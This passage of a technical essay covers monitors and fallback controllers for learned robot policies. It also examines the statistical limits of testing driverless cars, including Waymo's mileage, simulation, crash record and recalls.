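With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the 100 runs are equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5 percent. This holds for any score, even a useless one, because it limits only false alarms and does not guarantee that failures will be detected. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) vary the threshold during a run, since normal scores also rise and fall as a task proceeds.

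The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded. For any single set of 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate has about a 44 percent chance of being above 5 percent. In 14 simulated comparisons by Podolinsky and colleagues, a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target 57 to 71 percent of the time on familiar tasks, which is consistent with this. On new tasks, the kind of changed conditions the monitor is supposed to handle, exchangeability fails, and the threshold met its target at most 21 percent of the time.

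Their own procedure gives a stronger guarantee that, with 90 percent confidence, the false-alarm rate is below one limit and the share of failures caught in time is above another. If the calibration data can't support both limits, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 comparisons for false-alarm targets of 15 to 50 percent. When it did return one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held 40 to 86 percent of the time. The lack of a threshold is useful information for an engineer, but it can't reveal a change that happens after calibration.

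### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if novel conditions are rare. Suppose that 1 moment in 10,000 is novel, and that the monitor detects 95 percent of novel moments and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{novel}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.0094$$

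A million checks produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. At 50 checks per second, a million checks take about five and a half hours.

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula and report that at least 58 to 71 percent of their monitor's alarms are real. But failures were common in their tests. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 50 percent can reach 58 percent only if at least about 40 percent of runs fail. On a robot that rarely fails, a much smaller share of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

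The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it counts moments or whole runs. *SafeFall* (2025), a fall predictor for humanoids, misclassified 0.06 percent of stable states as falls with one setting and 0.16 percent with another that gave earlier warning. If errors were independent and the predictor ran 50 times per second, a rate of 0.06 percent would produce a false alarm every 33 seconds on average.

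One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. In the example above, the chance of three independent false alarms in a row is one in a million, while the monitor still detects 86 percent of novel conditions that last at least three moments. About 99 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But errors are rarely independent. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, stress that a robot's inputs are correlated over time, since a car usually drives through only one kind of weather on a trip. If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next moment, three in a row occur 0.81 percent of the time, and again only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

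Waiting also uses up time needed for recovery. For the standing quadruped, waiting two more time steps adds 40 milliseconds and lowers the switching point from 5.4 centimeters to less than 1 centimeter, so almost any sway would trigger the fallback.

Making the fallback cheap avoids this problem. If the fallback always prevents a loss of $L$ when the alarm is real, and a needless switch costs $C$, switching on every alarm pays as long as

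$$C<\frac{p}{1-p}\,L$$

where $p$ is the share of alarms that are real. At $p=0.0094$, preventing a fall that would cause \$2,000 of damage justifies needless switches that cost up to \$19 each. Slowing down for a second may cost less than that. Stopping a production line costs more.

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback to a Unitree Go2 quadruped that uses a depth camera to leap over gaps and climb onto platforms. When the images seem unreliable, the controller ignores them and the robot walks using only its joint and body-motion sensors. The researchers trained the policy to do this in simulation by sometimes hiding the terrain from it. The controller stops using the camera when a reliability score falls below 0.5 and resumes only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

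With badly corrupted images, the simulated robot crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95 to 100 percent of trials. Without the gate and the uncertainty estimate it relies on, the robot succeeded in 73 to 96 percent. A version that had never learned to walk without seeing the terrain failed every trial, so this fallback skill mattered more than detecting bad images. The trials did not include gaps or platforms, which the robot needs to see in advance. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on corruptions they had designed, but it also rejected two kinds that they had kept out of training.

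### Warning time and rescue

When a humanoid loses its balance, the fallback has only a fraction of a second to act. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, trained a monitor to predict whether a balancing controller could steady a Unitree G1 humanoid within 3 seconds. Because ordinary walking includes few states near the limit of recovery, they used a second learning program to steer the simulated robot into unfamiliar states and recorded whether the balancing controller recovered. The monitor treats any state still unfamiliar to it as unrecoverable.

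The evaluation covered 4,096 simulated trials at each of several push durations. The monitor never interrupted undisturbed walking. With the longest pushes, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a confident prediction of a fall and the torso hitting the ground. The monitor predicted every eventual fall, but switching to the balancing controller lowered the fall rate only from 12.2 to 8.9 percent, a reduction of about a quarter.

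The switch helped more when the walking policy had severe sensor noise and blackouts. Without pushes, falls dropped from 35 to 11 percent, but the monitor took control away in 93 percent of trials. Feng and colleagues expect a lower failure rate on real hardware, assuming its dynamics lie well within the randomization ranges. Their monitor therefore relies on the same realizability assumption as the policies it protects.

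When balance is beyond saving, a robot can still fall in a less damaging way. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained three policies for humanoid flips: one completes the flip, one abandons it and lands on its feet, and one falls while protecting the head and hands. For each of the first two, a network estimates

$$V_i(s)=\Pr\big(\text{only the feet touch the ground in the next second}\mid s,\pi_i\big)$$

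where $\pi_i$ is the policy that would be in control. The robot continues the flip while its estimate is high enough, aborts if only the abort policy's estimate is, and otherwise falls protectively.

In simulation, the network for the flip detected 91.7 percent of falls without a false alarm, an average of 0.42 seconds in advance. On a real LimX Oli humanoid, it correctly classified all 13 side flips, eight successful and five failed. The absence of false alarms in only eight successful flips is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31 percent. Under randomized disturbances in simulation, the whole system reduced the share of flips in which the head hit the ground from 27.7 to 1.6 percent, but it also lowered the success rate from 62.1 to 59.6 percent.

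Ju and colleagues also tested each policy under stronger randomization than it had trained with. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which each policy met its own goal.

| Randomization relative to training | Flip completed | Abort ended in a stable stance | Fall kept the head off the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice as strong | 86 | 89 | 98 |
| Four times as strong | 15 | 62 | 96 |

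A good fallback should still work in conditions where the main policy no longer does. This is easier to achieve for the abort policy and the protective fall because their goals are easier than the main policy's. On the real robot, the abort policy succeeded in 17 of 19 manually triggered trials and the protective fall in 12 of 16, so neither guarantees a safe outcome.

### Robots without a safe stop

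Many machines can simply stop, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop has to run a controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe position. In some states, a safe stop is no longer possible. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), the robot commits to a stop only if two separate estimates indicate that it will work, and otherwise damps its fall.

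A fallback can also create hazards. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands on a busy road because its vision system becomes unreliable. Driverless cars have caused similar trouble by stopping in traffic. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend designing the monitor, the decision rule and the fallback together, and point out that the fallback may need its own source of information. A fallback that uses the same failed camera as the policy offers little protection.

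### What monitors miss

A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can misjudge danger. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, a drone's failure to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is unlikely to matter, but failing to detect a nearby tree could cause a crash. If the tree were of a common kind, the monitor would rank the bird as the bigger problem.

A dangerous change can leave every monitored signal normal until it is too late to respond. A quadruped with a weak battery may walk normally, because walking needs little power, and then fail in the middle of its first jump. Feng and colleagues describe a faster version of this problem, in which a slipping foot and a firm step look nearly identical at the moment of contact but have very different outcomes.

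No monitor can detect every novelty. A monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate must accept 99 percent of ordinary readings without an alarm. Whichever signal it uses, it will miss any new condition that produces only readings it accepts. Sinha and colleagues conclude that provable safety is virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list everything in the environment that affects a learned component.

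### Can wide randomization hide warning signs?

In principle, wide randomization can make a monitor less sensitive. Suppose the quadruped normally swings a leg forward in 0.30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.01 seconds between steps, and a crack lengthens the swing to 0.34 seconds. If swing times vary by the same amount in the simulations used to calibrate the monitor, a 1 percent false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about 0.323 seconds, and the monitor catches 95 percent of the slow steps. If wide ranges of mass and motor strength raise the standard deviation in simulation to 0.04 seconds, the threshold rises to 0.393 seconds and the monitor catches almost none of them.

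Calibrating on the healthy real robot instead would restore the lower threshold, no matter how wide a range of conditions the policy was trained on. The engineer would need enough data from normal operation, but no examples of cracked legs.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding when to widen the randomization ranges. The researchers train an ensemble of critics, networks that predict future reward, to agree on data from the current ranges and disagree on data from just outside them. If the critics disagree on recordings from the target system, the researchers widen the ranges and train again until the disagreement falls below a threshold. By design, this removes the warning sign, which makes sense if the policy has learned to handle the added conditions.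 But agreement shows only that the critics predict similar rewards, which they could also do for a policy that has learned to walk on its knees.

A robust policy can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When Yang and colleagues doubled the trunk's mass mid-walk, their most robust policy followed the commanded speed almost as accurately as before. A monitor that measured speed error would have had much less to detect than with the plain network under the same load. The residual observer's prediction errors would still have revealed the added mass. The experiment is evidence that robustness can hide warning signs, but it doesn't show that wider randomization ranges do, because all the policies had trained with the same loads.

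## What simulated and real miles show about driverless cars

Driverless taxis get a broader test than any staged trial because they encounter whatever is on the road. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That record reflects the combination of driving software, maps, limits on where and when the cars drive, and remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance.

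### The long tail

Driving involves very many kinds of rare event, which together cause a substantial share of the problems. Engineers call these the long tail. Examples include a sofa falling off a truck, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a street flooding. One driver may go years without encountering any of these, but a large fleet often encounters events like them.

A short calculation shows why a fleet keeps meeting new kinds of event. Suppose that events of kind $i$ occur at random, $\lambda_i$ times per mile on average. The chance that the fleet has not met this kind after $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda_i n}$, so the rate of first-time events is

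$$R(n)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 kinds of event each occur once per million miles, 10,000 kinds each occur once per 100 million miles, and a million kinds each occur once per 10 billion miles. Each group produces 100 events per million miles. The table shows how many of those events are the first of their kind.

| Miles driven so far | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million | Once per 10 billion | All first-time events |
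|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 million | 37 | 99 | 100 | 236 |
| 10 million | 0 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| 271.3 million | 0 | 7 | 97 | 104 |

Between the last two rows, the fleet drives 27 times as far, but the rate of first-time events falls by only 45 percent. Although these numbers are invented, the rate falls slowly whenever a large share of events belongs to kinds so rare that the fleet has probably not encountered them yet.

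An operator can estimate this share without listing the kinds of event it hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. In the example, after 10 million miles the fleet has had 3,000 events, and about 1,900 kinds have occurred exactly once. That gives an estimate that 63 percent of the next events will be of a new kind, which matches the 190 out of 300 in the table. The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts events into kinds. It also doesn't measure danger, since a car can handle most new objects in its lane by braking, as it does for familiar ones.

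### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. Their benchmark was the US death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car has a probability $F$ of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the cars are safer than the benchmark, $n$ must be so large that cars exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death:

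$$(1-F)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3.0}{F}$$

With $F=1.09\times10^{-8}$, this comes to 275 million miles. The same reasoning gave a failure rate of up to 53 percent for ANYmal's four flawless missions. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Other aims require much more driving. The number of deaths in a given distance varies by chance, and its relative uncertainty is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ after $x$ deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent therefore requires enough driving to observe 96 deaths. The table gives the miles required for three aims.

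| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80 percent chance of proving a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving an improvement of only 5 percent in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. Running day and night at 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance in the table and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles.

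The time needed to drive 8.8 billion miles depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, a contributor asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) put Waymo's total at nearly 200 million miles in February 2026, and the company added more than 70 million by the end of June. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take around 50 years.

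Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in the simplest calculation. Cars with the benchmark death rate would have a 5.2 percent chance of covering Waymo's distance without a death. The comparison is rough because the benchmark includes motorcycles, trucks and every type of road. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which is doubtful for a car whose software keeps changing. Strictly, the mileage count should restart with each release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that research on other safety features does the same. Pooling can measure the effect of the service as a whole, but it can't show that the current version is safe.

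### What a simulated mile is worth

Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, most of the targets in the table would be within reach. To see why it doesn't, split the real rate of fatal crashes per mile into two parts:

$$\lambda_{\text{real}}=\sum_s f_s\,c_s+\lambda_{\text{other}}$$

Here $f_s$ is how often scenario $s$ occurs per real mile, $c_s$ is the chance that it ends in a fatal crash, and $\lambda_{\text{other}}$ is the rate of fatal crashes from everything the simulator leaves out. If a sofa lies in the lane once per million miles, and one such encounter in 1,000 is fatal, sofas contribute 0.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A simulator can help estimate $c_s$, but even ten billion simulated miles without a fatal crash would not reduce the uncertainty in $\lambda_{\text{other}}$.

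Even for the part that the simulator covers, the estimate is accurate only if the simulated sensors lead to the same mistakes as the real ones. If the software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk with the real camera and none with the simulated camera, $c_s$ comes out too low. Engineers can check this by running the software on matching real and simulated scenes and comparing what it detects.

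Simulated road users have to behave realistically too. In a replay of a recorded drive, they follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that do react may always give way, which makes aggressive driving look safe.

Finally, engineers fill simulators with difficult scenes because they learn little from ordinary driving, so the results must be reweighted by how often each scenario occurs on real roads, as in the importance sampling described earlier. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring a frequency to within 20 percent takes 96 occurrences, or 9.6 billion real miles for an event that happens once per 100 million miles. For the rarest events, simulation therefore doesn't remove the need for all those miles unless their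 frequency is already known from another source.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving one of the cars. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 percent of them. Because these scenarios came from real crashes and weren't chosen for effect, they are better evidence than a collection of difficult scenes. But a driverless car can also fail in ways that people rarely do, and records of human crashes include few examples of those failures.

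### How Waymo builds its scenarios

Many of Waymo's simulated scenes start from recorded drives. Engineers can send the car along a different route, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or change the time of day and the weather. Varying the light and weather is much like the domain randomization of camera images that Tobin and colleagues introduced, except that Waymo's scenes look real.

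In February 2026 Waymo announced a generative model that can create scenes from a written description. It builds on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) to go with the camera images. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

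Waymo claims that its simulations prepare its cars for rare situations and set a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its claim that the model can simulate events the fleet has never observed is plausible, since the model learned from videos that show far more than Waymo's cars have recorded. But the announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated sensor data match real recordings, or for how much the cars improved. If no Waymo car has recorded an event, there may be no real lidar data to compare with the simulation.

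Generating a scene also doesn't ensure that the car will respond correctly to it. One of the February examples was a suburban street under standing floodwater. Two months later, a real Waymo car detected floodwater on a road and kept driving.

### The crash record

The strongest evidence for driverless cars comes from comparing their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The table covers the 271.3 million miles. The counts in its first three rows are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

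| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 |

With only three crashes in the first row, chance makes the size of that reduction uncertain, but it is very probably between 85 and 99 percent. These miles contained every factor on those streets, including the ones no engineer had listed, so they put an upper limit on the rate of serious crashes from all causes, which no amount of simulation could have done. That rate was probably no more than about 3.2 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers.

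Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tried to count only crashes serious enough for a police report, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. It covers only surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas that don't get much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Including them is right for measuring how the taxis affect overall road safety, but it makes the benchmark lenient for judging how well the taxis drive.

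Crash counts also miss failures that happen to end without a collision. For those, the better sources are recall reports and investigations.

### School buses

Companies that recall a vehicle in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. For a driverless car, the recall is often a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars drove past stopped school buses.

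Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The features that prevent blocking had not caused this behavior before the update.

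Waymo had therefore modeled school buses, but its software mishandled them. The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software, and miles driven before August 2025 could not have revealed it. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, soon after the release had reached most cars, and by November 17 the company had updated all 3,067 of them.

Waymo reported no collisions from this behavior, which is only mildly reassuring. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company about a letter that listed 19 passings. Having no collisions in 19 passings is consistent with a collision risk of up to 15 percent per passing.

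On January 12, 2026, after the update, a different part of the system failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus. The car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Here the fallback failed: the car was unsure, stopped and asked for help, and the help was wrong. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

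The update may not have solved the original problem either. NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

The flood recall involved a factor that the software recognized but handled badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, but the event that prompted it came only after some 200 million driverless miles, as a long tail of rare events would lead us to expect.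 Waymo's first remedy was to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely.

Closed freeway lanes are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that entered construction zones in April and May 2026. Six in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the San Francisco cars either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognize the construction zone. Giving a known hazard the wrong priority is mishandling. Failing to recognize the zone could mean that the cones were arranged unlike anything in training, but the report doesn't cover this.

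Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company then updated the software again, and within days three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped all freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 areas.

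*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the resulting recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. A second recall, filed at the same time, concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still working on a fix for that problem at the end of November.

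All 13 entries in the spring incidents happened on three days, with five cars on one day and seven on another. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same place, so a rare fault can turn up in many cars at once. A thousand cars driving a mile each are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand independent miles.

### Weighing the record against the incidents

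Some crashes involve no obviously new factor. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars. The open question is whether the car should have been going more slowly with children nearby.

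None of these cases clearly involved something that nobody at Waymo could have foreseen. This fits the earlier finding that simulation searches mostly turn up unexpected combinations of familiar factors. But this is partly a selection effect, since a recall report describes a fault that engineers have noticed and can explain.

One can argue that the cars have a far better crash record than people despite all these surprises, since a serious crash usually needs several things to go wrong at once. When a Waymo car passed a school bus, for instance, its systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians were still working. The counterargument is that hundreds of millions of miles of driving did not prevent any of the incidents, and that two software updates for closed lanes were not enough.

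Both are right, because they are about different things. The crash record is strong evidence about average harm on the kinds of street where the cars have driven most. It is much weaker evidence about a new software release, and almost no evidence about freeways, which the comparison leaves out and where many of the incidents occurred.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The engineering standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". They arise when no component has broken but the system as designed can't cope with a situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

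| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Keep them that way | Redesign the system or restrict its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | No specific action | Search for them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |

The school-bus fault moved through several of these categories. In early September 2025 it was hazardous and unknown. By October Waymo's engineers knew about it, and the November update was supposed to make the situation safe. NHTSA is now checking whether it did. Keeping cars off flood-prone roads and freeways is one way to restrict a system's use.

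Developers can't test unknown scenarios one by one, so the standard calls for a criterion of acceptable risk, such as a crash rate below that of human drivers, and a target amount of testing to support it. Setting that target requires the same mileage calculation as before. Developers can add simulation and deliberate searches for failures, and the standard also calls for monitoring the system after release. A falling rate of first-time events would be some evidence that few unknown hazards remain. But the standard provides no way to prove that a list of scenarios is complete, and it allows for some remaining risk.

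### What carries over to other robots

Waymo's crash rates apply only to Waymo's cars on the streets where they drove. They are not evidence that a quadruped trained in simulation will cope with a cracked leg, or even that another company's taxis are safe. They also don't show whether wide randomization protects against unmodeled factors. Testing that would require comparing two fleets that differed only in their training, but Waymo's figures pool every version of its software.

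The same arithmetic applies to other robots, and the required testing is more feasible for most of them than for cars. Suppose a warehouse wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its quadrupeds fall and damage something less than once per 10,000 hours. It would need about 30,000 hours without such a fall, which 100 robots working eight hours a day would complete in 38 days. The result would apply only to that warehouse and that version of the policy. If all the robots walk on the same dry floor, the test provides no information about how they would perform on an oily one.

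Much of Waymo's response to its failures also depended on running the fleet itself. The company owns the cars, monitors them, and can update them or take them off a type of road within days. A company that sells robots for home use may have none of these advantages, so a fault that a taxi operator would notice within weeks could go unreported for much longer.
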